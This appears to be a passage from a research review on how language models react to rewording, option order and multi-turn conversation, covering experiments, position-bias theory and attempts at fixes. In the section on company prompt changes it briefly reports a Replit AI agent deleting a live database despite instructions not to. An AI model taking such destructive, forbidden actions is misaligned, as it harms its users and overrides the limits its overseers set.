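Averaged over all models and six tasks, scores on the joined pieces were 95.1% of those on the original instructions, while scores in conversation were 39% lower than on the originals. Rewording and any detail lost in splitting the instructions therefore explain only a small part of the drop. The comparison even slightly favours the conversations, because a model could make several attempts and a conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

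Receiving the facts late explains only part of the remaining drop. In a further test, the user repeated every piece in one last message, and GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway back to its 93.0 on the original instructions. It scored 90.9 on the joined version, which also gave it all the facts together, so the 14.3-point gap must come from the earlier conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers.

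If a user's first message leaves out numbers the model needs, the model would do better to ask for them than to guess. But a guess at this stage is not instability under rewording, because the first message contains less information than the full instruction. Only the final answer, given after the user has supplied every fact, should match the answer to the full instruction.

Laban and Hayashi also ran each instruction ten times and compared a model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th. In conversation, the gap more than doubled to about 50 points, while the 90th percentile fell by only 16%. They conclude that models lose mostly reliability and only a little ability. But on the four tasks that are scored pass or fail, the same pattern would appear after any moderate fall in the success rate. With the usual percentile calculation, the gap is 100 points whenever a model passes at least two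 of the ten runs and fails at least two. A model that passes 90% of the time on every instruction would show that gap on about 26% of instructions, and a model that passes 60% of the time would show it on about 95%. Both would still have a 90th percentile close to 100.

The simulated user also differs from a real one. It revealed one fact per message, which may be unusually slow, although the drop also appeared in a smaller test, with two models, that split the instruction into just two pieces. But the simulated user always supplied every fact eventually and never strayed from the subject, so Laban and Hayashi think real conversations probably go worse.

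Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores fall but attribute this to a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret them, not to a lack of capability. They report that a method aimed at this mismatch considerably reduces the loss across a range of models. The high scores on the joined pieces support their view that the models do not lack capability. The size of the loss in current models is less certain, because the strongest models Laban and Hayashi tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025.

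### Medical advice to the public

A trial with real people avoids the problems of a simulated user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant had to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario, drawn from a set of ten, and what to do about it, such as whether to seek care. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used other sources.

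Models now score almost perfectly on medical licensing examinations, but the people using them did not show the same ability. According to the researchers' institute, people are better off with an online search or their own judgement. Because participants were randomly assigned, the study is good evidence about how people and models perform together, but it does not show which part of the conversation went wrong.

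The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information too. Missing facts are a different problem from sensitivity to wording. Suppose a man with a severe headache and a stiff neck writes only "my head is killing me". Changing his words to "I have a severe headache" should not affect the advice, but mentioning the stiff neck should, because the two symptoms together can indicate meningitis.

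Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the model four versions of each message: the original, one in clinical language with no added facts, one in the patient's own style with the missing facts restored, and one with both changes. If only the restored facts improve the advice, the model needs to ask better questions. If the clinical language also improves it, the model is sensitive to wording. To test a third possibility, that people misread or ignore good advice, researchers would need to compare the model's last message with what each person then decided.

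Bean and colleagues also conclude from the trial that neither existing benchmarks nor interactions with simulated users predict the difficulties people have when they use the models. This is a reason to treat the 39% loss that Laban and Hayashi report as evidence about how models behave in one kind of conversation, not as an estimate of the loss in everyday use.

### A laboratory test of medical wording

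*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested wording more directly by editing questions from MedMCQA, the set of Indian medical entrance questions used in the MedGemma study. It compared GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medical text on 100 questions. One set of edits replaced medical terms with synonyms, and the other rearranged or rephrased sentences.

The share of valid responses was 98 to 99% on the original questions, about 96% after the synonym changes and 93 to 95% after the sentence changes. Alkaeed concludes that accuracy fell, but his formula counts valid responses, which need not be correct. With 100 questions, a fall from 99% to 94% is five responses, some of which may only have been badly formatted.

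The edits are also doubtful. One example replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. Two of the models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are designed to analyse text rather than write it, and Alkaeed used them without further training, so it is unclear how they produced valid responses. His claim that small changes of phrasing can lead to dangerous advice may be true, but he supports it mainly with a few examples.

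Alkaeed measured valid replies to examination questions, while the trial measured what people decided after a conversation, so their figures can't be compared directly. Alkaeed's edits kept nearly all the clinical facts and changed the results by a few points, a modest effect similar to that of typos on benchmark scores. The reanalysis of MedPerturb likewise found that most of its edits to patient messages had no more effect than an ordinary paraphrase. People in the trial, however, often left clinical facts out. Missing information therefore seems likely to cause more bad medical advice than unusual wording does, although nobody has measured both in the same conversations.

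### When a company changes its own prompt

Rabanser and colleagues cite several failures in deployed products. An AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They argue that tests of consistency and robustness could have revealed such weaknesses before release. However, they did not run the tests on those products, and an agent that ignores an instruction once may ignore it however it is worded.

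Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a better-documented case. Claude Code is an agent that writes software. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints that it had become worse, Anthropic traced them to three changes, only one of which concerned wording:

- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The model went on working but increasingly without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the fault on April 10.
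- On April 16, it added limits on length to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. It removed them on April 20.

The new lines told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

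This is direct evidence that a short addition to a prompt can make a widely used product worse and still pass the developer's tests. A word limit is a new instruction, and a model that follows it has less room to explain its work, so this is not evidence of instability under harmless rewording. The new lines also cannot account for most of the complaints, which began in early March, because they were in use for only four days in April. Anthropic says the lines made the product worse in combination with other changes to the prompt. The 3% drop comes from one of several tests, and Anthropic does not give its margin of error, although the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

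The report also shows that such effects are hard to detect from users' complaints. Each of the three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague decline that Anthropic at first could not tell from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model, measure the effect of each line, and introduce risky changes gradually. These checks would detect a harmful instruction, but to find out whether its wording mattered, Anthropic would also have to try the same word limits in several phrasings, and the report does not describe such a test.

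## Theory and measurements inside the model

Tests of finished answers, like the ones Anthropic ran on Claude Code, can show that a change to the prompt had an effect, but not how. With open-weight models, researchers can also read and alter the numbers a model calculates between the prompt and the answer. They have used this access to study why models favour text in some positions and what rewording changes inside the model.

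### How order enters the calculation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's state, and every layer updates all the states. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final state, so earlier text in the prompt can affect the prediction only if information from it reaches the last position.

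In each layer, attention moves information between tokens by giving each one a weighted average of the tokens' states, with weights that depend on their content. A causal mask limits the average to the token itself and earlier ones, since the model learns by predicting text it has not yet seen. A residual connection adds the result to the token's old state. Positional encoding makes the weights also depend on the tokens' positions, and common methods favour nearby tokens.

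Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each one draws equally on itself and every earlier token. There are no residual connections yet. After one layer, the last token's state is one third of each token. In the second layer it again takes a third of each state, but the second token's state is now half first token and half second, and its own is a mixture of all three. The shares become:

- first token: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.61
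- second token: 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.28
- third token: 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11

The first token gains because it is part of every mixture, while the last token is part of only its own.

Suppose each layer also averages the attention result with a copy of the old state, a simple stand-in for the residual connection. After two layers, the shares of the first, middle and last tokens are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, which is already a U shape. The last token keeps much of its own state and the first is in every mixture, but the middle token has neither advantage.

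The shape depends on the number of layers and the strength of attention. After two more layers of the same kind, the shares are 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20, which no longer form a U. If attention supplies only 3% of each update instead of half, the shares still form a U after 30 layers (0.27, 0.18 and 0.55).

### Three theories of position bias

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the example without residual connections. As layers are added, the first token's share of every state approaches 100%, whatever the text says. The share of the token in position j after t layers is at most

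C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1, so it shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that the network's weights stay within bounds. It works because attention gives every permitted token at least a little weight, which always leaves a route back to the first token. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the process but does not stop it.

Positional encoding has the opposite effect. One common method subtracts m from a token's attention score for every step of distance. Wu and colleagues calculate that, under this method, the most influential token after t layers is about t/(e^m − 1) places back. If m is 0.1, that is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 190 after 20.

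Real models do not concentrate all their influence on the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, address it by adding residual connections of varying strength. They describe layer t as

Rₜ = (1 − λₜ)I + λₜAₜ

where I copies every state unchanged, Aₜ contains the attention weights and λₜ is the share that attention supplies. Multiplying the Rₜ of all layers gives each token's share of the last state. (The three-token example used a λ of 1/2.) They prove that further layers under a causal mask move influence towards the start. Stronger residual connections move it towards the end, as do positional encodings that favour recent text.

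With unlimited layers, the result depends on whether the sum of all the λₜ is infinite. If it is, as for any constant λ or for λₜ = 1/t, only the first token has any influence. If the sum is finite, as for λₜ = 1/t², later tokens keep some influence. Real models have a few dozen layers, so the measured values of λₜ matter more than this limit.

Herasimchyk and colleagues measured those values in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and used them to predict how influence varies along a prompt. They compared the prediction with how much a tiny change to each token altered the probability of the model's predicted next token. They measured error as the average distance influence would have to move for the two profiles to match, as a share of the prompt's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error averaged 0.09. It was 0.62 without residual connections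 and 0.60 with λ fixed at 1/2.

Those two baselines are easy to beat because they put nearly all the influence on the first token. The error of such a profile equals the average position of the measured influence, so that position was about 62% of the way through the prompt. A flat profile, with an average position of 50%, might have come much closer than either baseline. A better test of the theory is an experiment that strengthened or weakened attention in six models. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change at the start and end of the prompt in all 24 comparisons.

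Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, objects that values measured in trained models can't show that the bias existed before training. An untrained network has random weights, so its attention is nearly uniform, as in the three-token example. Let x be a token's position in a long prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With H layers and no residual connections, the density of influence at x is

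(ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, influence is spread evenly across the prompt. With two layers, the first tenth of the prompt has 33% of the influence, and with four layers it has 80%. Residual connections add a spike in influence at the last token. Chowdhury found the predicted U shape in untrained versions of GPT-2 and the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B. Removing Qwen2's positional encoding made almost no difference.

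The paper describes the middle of the prompt as a "dead zone" where influence is of order 1/(H − 1)!, with H the number of layers, but this applies only without residual connections. For 24 layers, the formula gives about 4 × 10⁻²³, whereas the lowest influence measured in the untrained network was roughly a hundredth of the peak.

In this theory, the right-hand side of the U is only one token wide. No other token has more influence than the one before it, so a document near the end of a prompt would have less influence than one in the middle. In the trained Qwen2, the right-hand side covers the last 10 to 15% of the prompt, so training seems to create much of the advantage that late documents have.

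| | Wu and colleagues | Herasimchyk and colleagues | Chowdhury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | none | strength measured in each layer | same strength in every layer |
| Attention weights | any, within bounds | from position alone, or averaged over many texts | uniform |
| Main result | first token dominates as layers are added | influence is often U-shaped, depending on λₜ | U shape exists before training |
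| Tested on | very small attention-only networks | ten trained models | Qwen2-0.5B and GPT-2 |
| Role of training | some training data produces a U shape | supplies the values of λₜ | deepens an existing U shape |

### Why an untrained bias does not settle the matter

A bias in the untrained network does not determine how the trained model behaves. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the matching item among eight and give its label. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early positions, but accuracy did not follow a U shape. The U shape appeared when the match was always first or last in the training data and the network had positional encoding.

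Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, also give training a larger role. They trained models from scratch on tasks that required short-term and long-term memory, and the U shape emerged when the models learned both together. They see it as an adaptation to the kinds of retrieval that training demands. This view is compatible with the mathematical analysis by Huan and Yuan (2026). *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* shows that the causal mask can amplify early text and residual connections can pass on a bias towards the end, but that neither alone necessarily produces a U shape.

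Chowdhury reports that training Qwen2 increased the ratio between the highest and lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000, and concludes that standard training does not overcome the original bias. But the tenfold increase means that the architecture is not the only cause of the bias. Part of the increase may be useful, because the most recent words in ordinary text usually predict the next word best.

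Influence also differs from accuracy. Most words in the middle of a long text do not help predict the next word, so their average influence can be tiny even if the model can find one of them when a question requires it. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and retrieval for later work, and Chowdhury does not claim that influence measures retrieval. The "Lost in the Middle" effect on accuracy has nearly disappeared in several recent models at moderate lengths in English, even though transformers still use causal masks and residual connections.

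Architecture can't explain all position preferences in short prompts either, since Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, showed a very strong preference in one task and a slight one in another.

### Weaker truth signals in unfamiliar text

Nobody seems to have derived a comparable theory for wording, so researchers have had to rely on measurements. A theory of position can average over the content of the text, but rewording changes that content, and the effect depends on what the model learned about those words.

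Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether unfamiliar wording weakens a model's internal distinction between true and false statements. They used statements from four datasets and ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, inverting the word order like the film character Yoda, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. For each version, they trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the statement's last token to predict whether the statement is true.

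They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. To measure how unfamiliar a text was to the model, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity closely tracked how often the phrases appeared in that data.

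Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. The AUC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less familiar, and similar declines appeared across the datasets and in most of the models. The signal weakened about as fast on MMLU questions that the model normally answered correctly. Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on text altered in the same way, so the decline can't come from a probe that works only on clean text.

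The size of the effect is less clear. It is reported as a standardised slope of AUC against perplexity. With one predictor, a fully standardised slope equals the correlation, so it can't go below −1, but the published slope for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU is −1.76. Another analysis of the same model and dataset, with the same type of probe, gives −0.53.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because translation made the signal much weaker without raising perplexity, though mistakes by the translation program may partly explain this. Negation affected neither measure when the probe was non-linear. Heavy typos can also remove information that any reader would need. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their edits are unnatural and that suitable paraphrases are hard to generate automatically. Their results are therefore better evidence about damaged or oddly ordered text than about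 normal paraphrases.

It is also uncertain what the probes detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, including false associations, rather than whether the statement is true. On that view, unfamiliar text weakens recall. Weaker recall would still be a change inside the model, and faulty grading of the model's written answers can't explain it when the probes read internal states.

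### A correct count and a wrong answer

A model can answer wrongly even when it has the information it needs. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) asked models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 when the words were separated by spaces and 10 when they were separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars. Probes could read the correct number from the model's states in nearly every layer, even when its answer was wrong.

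Venkatesh traced the wrong answer largely to a late feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token's state separately. He followed the answer through the layers by converting each intermediate state into a number as if it were the final state. The table shows the results for five wordings of the instruction, before and after layer 26 of 28.

| Wording | Number before layer 26 | Number after layer 26 | Final answer |
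|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The wording clearly changes the state that reaches the late layer. But the number decoded from that state does not determine the answer, since the original wording and "how many" both decode to 10 before the layer and only the original decodes to 14 after it. Each state contains thousands of numbers, and the decoding shows only the most probable digit, so the two states may differ in ways it misses. None of the other four wordings produced 14, although Venkatesh says the error survives most rewordings.

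When he replaced the block's output with its average from lists of different words, the answer changed from 14 to 11, so the block contributes to the error but is not its only cause. The claim that the model holds the correct count is also uncertain, because each additional apple made the probe's prompts longer. The probe may have detected the prompt's length rather than a count that the model could use.

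Haller and colleagues found a signal that weakens when the wording changes, while Venkatesh found one that persists but does not affect the answer. Someone who saw only the wrong answers could not tell these failures apart.

### Tracing a change of stance

Probes show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by copying an internal state from one run into another. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) applied it to four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters as they rated political statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

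They rewrote 239 statements in six ways. Two of these, negations and opposites, reversed the meaning. The other four were meant to preserve it, such as changing active to passive or turning "organizers should be able to request a certificate" into a sentence that begins "It is the certificate that". People checked the rewrites, but the last kind adds emphasis and may slightly change how a reader understands the sentence.

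The meaning-preserving rewrites typically moved Gemma 3 4B's ratings by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points between repeated runs. Qwen3 14B's ratings moved by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Larger models also took the wrong side less often, but partly because they gave more neutral ratings. Huang and colleagues counted only pairs in which the model clearly took a side on both statements, and Qwen3 14B took a clear side on only about half of the statements.

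To trace a change, they ran the original statement and stored the state of the prompt's last token at a given layer. They then ran the rewritten statement, replaced the corresponding state with the stored one, and measured how much of the difference between the ratings disappeared. A score of 1 means the original ratings returned in full, and 0 means the replacement had no effect. Replacing the full state in the middle and late layers restored the original ratings best. Replacing only the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part had much less effect.

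Replacing the last token's state in the last layer must restore the original ratings, because the model calculates its rating from that state. The layer where restoration begins is more informative, because it shows when the model's stance reaches the last position. Huang and colleagues note that the method finds where an intervention is enough to restore the answer, not where the change originated.

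The tracing in the two larger models covered only negations and opposites, and only pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its stance. Those results therefore describe only how a justified change reaches the answer. The evidence about unwanted changes after harmless rewording comes from the two 4-billion-parameter models. The pattern was similar for both kinds of rewrite, which suggests that a stance reaches the answer by much the same route whether or not it should have changed.

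### From small models to larger ones

The architectural explanation of position effects has the widest support, because Herasimchyk and colleagues tested it on models of up to 176 billion parameters. However, their main tests used prompts of only 256 tokens, and their longer tests used 2,048. People often worry about position in far longer prompts.

The specific counting error does not carry over even within one model family. Qwen2.5-1.5B made it, but the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters counted ten apples correctly. They failed instead when the fifth word was "banana", answering 10 and 8 when there were nine apples. The 3-billion-parameter model gave the banana extra attention in 10 of its 36 layers, which Venkatesh takes as another case of information that is present but does not reach the answer. Larger models may well fail in the same general way, but researchers would have to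 check each one separately.

Model size has no consistent effect on how robust the truth signals are. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline of the models Haller and colleagues compared with one type of probe. When they instead asked the Llama models whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers, the larger models were slightly more robust.

None of these experiments on wording used a model that reasons at length before it answers. In such a model, the last state of the prompt determines only the first token of the reasoning, and thousands more may follow before the answer. A patching experiment would have to trace the change through all of them. Outside researchers also can't read the internal states of closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, so they have to infer causes from changes in the answers.

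## Attempts to make models more stable

A fix can also test an explanation of why a model is unstable. If researchers remove the suspected cause and the model becomes stable, that supports the explanation, although the fix may have worked in another way, such as by making the model better at the task. A fix that fails counts against the explanation only if it removed the suspected cause.

### Voting over wordings and orders

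The simplest fix doesn't change the model. The user asks the same question in several wordings or option orders and takes the most common answer. Suppose each version is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent. A vote of five is right when at least three versions are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 84%

Errors are rarely independent, because a question that is hard in one wording is usually hard in the others. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 70%, but a majority vote over five wordings is right 99% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, or about 75% overall. On a question that the model gets right in only 30% of wordings, voting reduces the chance of a right answer to 16%.

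Khan and colleagues presented each question with its answer options in four rotated orders and averaged the probabilities that two small Qwen3 models gave each option. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.8% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. If the errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, a vote of four would have reached about 63% and 85%, so most of the errors must have recurred across the different orders.

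The models also remained sensitive to order. Khan and colleagues compared the average over the four rotations with the average over four rotations of the reversed list. The two averages gave different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, down from 42% and 28% with single orders. Each average included every option in every position once, so a fixed preference for one letter should largely have cancelled out. The remaining changes must come mostly from something else, such as which options are next to each other.

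Voting helped the decision model Laya even less. Khan and L report that a vote weighted by confidence raised the model's accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7% but required 4.1 times the computation.

### More orders or more precise numbers

Someone running a model on their own computer has to weigh trying extra orderings of the input against other uses of the same computation. Models normally store each parameter in 16 bits, and rounding the parameters to fewer bits reduces the resources each run needs. Khan and colleagues measured these resources as the amount of parameter data the computer reads, with one 16-bit run as the unit.

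| Setting | Cost | Accuracy, 0.6B model | Accuracy, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 16 bits, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 4 bits, four orders | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.7% |
| 6 bits, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 16 bits, four orders | 4.00 | 54.8% | 71.2% |

They recommend using 6-bit parameters and putting whatever is left toward running up to four orders. Rounding to 4 bits did more damage than four orders could make up for. They could not explain why 6 bits scored slightly higher than 16, and they don't claim that rounding improves a model. They simulated the rounding with a very simple method, and better methods lose less accuracy at 4 bits.

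### Subtracting a constant preference

If a model simply favours one position, a tester could estimate that preference and remove it without extra runs. Liu and colleagues tried this in their study of decision models, applying eight fixes to the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. They measured the gap between the model's average accuracy and the share of questions it answered correctly in every order tested.

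The gap was initially 10.4 points. Dividing out an estimated preference for each position raised it to 12.5, and a correction fitted on labelled questions left it at 10.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity comes mainly from effects specific to each question. However, their training data had the right answer equally often in every position, so training was unlikely to give this model a general preference. The same corrections might work better on a model trained on less balanced data.

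Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, examine a similar cause for typos and layout changes. Harmless edits may push a model's internal numbers in a consistent direction on average, as well as scattering them at random. In their simplest theorem, a model output stays within a distance ε of its original value with probability at least 1 − φ, where

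ε = C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

C is the largest average shift on any of the m prompts. The second term covers the random scatter and grows with the size of the edits (c), the number of input values (n) and how strongly the output reacts to them (γ). Lowering γ shrinks only the second term, so a large C has to be corrected separately. The proposed fix is to subtract a constant from the output.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above 0, and two prompts score −1 and +1. If typos add 1.5 to both, the scores become 0.5 and 2.5, and the model wrongly answers "yes" to the first prompt. Subtracting 1.5 from each score corrects the error. But if typos move the scores towards each other, to 0.5 and −0.5, subtracting a constant can't correct both answers. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in their experiments, as well as cases where the edits helped. A consistent shift therefore explains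 some of the instability, but a constant correction can't remove all of it.

### A comparison of methods

Most researchers test their own fix under their own conditions. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several fixes under the same conditions, using eight open models with at most 9 billion parameters and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They changed the capitalisation, separators, spacing and option labels in the prompts, and compared how much scores varied across ten formats with each method and with an ordinary prompt containing two solved examples.

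Batch calibration did best. It averages the model's probabilities over a batch of questions and adjusts them so that no answer is favoured overall. It raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six. Averaging the probabilities from several formats reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could pull down the average.

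They also fine-tuned the models on examples in varied formats, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This gave the highest accuracy, as expected, because it was the only one of these methods that trained the models on correct answers. But it reduced the spread for only one model and increased it for another.

The methods did less well when conditions changed. Batch calibration tends to spread a model's answers evenly across the classes, which causes errors when the correct answers are unevenly distributed. Seleznyov and colleagues made one class account for 90% of the examples in each task and ranked the methods again. Calibration's average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the ordinary prompt at 2.7.

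The fine-tuned models were tested on new combinations of familiar format features, such as a separator and a label style that had never appeared together in training. Accuracy and stability barely changed. This is weak evidence that the training generalises to unfamiliar formats, because the training had hardly improved stability on familiar ones. When the training data came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt.

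Scores were also always less stable when models wrote out their answers than when the most probable option was taken as the answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. Hua and colleagues found the opposite when a judge graded the written answers. Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match with the reference, so some of the instability they measured, which a fix would have to remove, may come from the grading.

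### Training on varied prompts

Developers often fine-tune a model on each task in several wordings, in the hope that it will learn to respond to the task itself. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from types of task not included in the training. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with a reference answer.

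Varied training helped the two small models most. When each training batch used only one template, the worst-template score of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.21 to 0.36, and that of Qwen3-0.6B from 0.31 to 0.45. For Llama-3.1-8B, several kinds of varied training lowered the worst-template score. Every method tested left a gap of 40 to 57% of performance between the best and worst templates. Some of that gap may come from answers in an unexpected form, which a word-overlap score penalises.

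They also tested two methods that add an explicit goal to the training. A consistency objective penalises the model for giving different probabilities to the answer under two wordings:

loss = λ₁ × error on the original + λ₂ × error on the paraphrase + λ₃ × difference between the two outputs

The weights λ set how much each part of the objective counts. A contrastive objective instead makes the model's internal states more similar for equivalent prompts and less similar for prompts that only look alike. Neither method reliably beat training on varied prompts alone.

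Measurements inside the models suggest why these objectives failed. The consistency objective gave both Llama models the most consistent outputs on familiar tasks, but on new tasks it made Llama-3.2-1B less consistent than any other kind of varied training did. The contrastive objective clearly separated prompts by meaning once the model had also read the answer, but hardly did so at the end of the prompt, where the model has to start answering. Because the training had not removed the inconsistency on new prompts, these failures don't show that inconsistent internal states are harmless.

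In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, an earlier master's thesis from the same project, Sadrieh (2026) found that, on average, 54% of the variation in an example's results came from the interaction between the example and the wording. A wording that helps with one example may hurt another, so no single wording is best for all of them. This also explains why a constant correction achieves so little.

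The thesis traces part of the problem to how training combines wordings. Each wording produces its own gradient, a list showing how much to raise or lower each parameter. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings called for changes in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment. (The 57% depends partly on how many wordings are compared, since every extra one is another chance to disagree.)

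Sadrieh's solution combines the adjustments that different wordings produce for each parameter. One version drops the smallest adjustments and averages only those of the rest that go in the majority direction. Another drops adjustments at random and enlarges the others to compensate. These methods nearly halved the variation within examples with little loss of accuracy, but only in models where training could change every parameter. The improvement supports the idea that conflicting adjustments contribute to instability.

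### Shuffled options

Shuffling the answer options during training is meant to teach a model to ignore their order. Khan and L fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 questions with shuffled options, and the share of test questions on which its answer depended on the order fell from 25.8% to 7.2%. Training on the same questions without shuffling lowered the share from 25.8% to 11.4%, so shuffling accounts for only 4.2 of the 18.6 points.

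Most of the improvement came from learning the task. Accuracy rose from 69% to about 86% with or without shuffling, and a model that can answer more questions correctly makes fewer guesses that depend on order. The same language model generated the training and test questions, so the benefit may be smaller on questions from other sources.

Liu and colleagues also ran a control, which showed that shuffling mainly kept further training from making the model less stable. The gap was 10.4 points after one round of training and 9.5 after four rounds with new orders each time. After four rounds with the same orders, it rose to 14.2, apparently because the model overfitted the repeated data.

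### Making order invisible to the model

A designer can also build a model whose answer cannot depend on the order of the options. In an ordinary transformer, option order enters through the causal mask and the positional encoding. Tree attention changes both, so that the words in each option attend only to the question and to that option, and every option's position numbers start from the same value. The model therefore computes the same internal state for an option wherever it appears in the list. A final step compares the options as an unordered set.

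Liu and colleagues tested this design on seven datasets and found no order effect. When they trained the model with it, average accuracy was 67.9%, the same as for the ordinary model, while accuracy under the worst order rose from 57.5% to 67.9%. Applying the change to an already trained model lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

The design guarantees this stability, so we can infer little from it about what caused the original problem. But the unchanged accuracy shows that the model was getting nothing useful from the order of the options or from reading one option in light of another. This may not hold for options such as "both of the above".

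Each training step took about 1.2 times as long. Answering took 39 milliseconds instead of 36 on short questions, and 598 instead of 413 on long texts. With averaging over eight random orders per question, the model answered about a fifth as many short questions per second and still had a gap of 3.5 points.

Khan and L got a similar result with Laya. When they trained it with a layout that hides the options from each other, its answer depended on their order for only 0.5% of questions, or about five of 951. Rounding could explain those few if the leading options were nearly tied.

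This approach suits a list of options because the program can identify exactly which parts are interchangeable. No comparable list covers every harmless rewording, so nobody can build in the same guarantee for paraphrases.

### Rewarding the use of relevant text

Lee and colleagues tried to train models to pick out relevant information from text that also contains irrelevant material. They built a training set of questions with and without distractors and compared three ways of using it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Their own method, RARE (Rationale-Aware Reward), adds a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information in a marked part of the model's reasoning, which a judge model checks against a reference passage.

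The extra reward is there because a correct final answer doesn't show whether the model used the right text, ignored it or guessed. The table shows harmonic means over 11 datasets with hard distractors.

| Model | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
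| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

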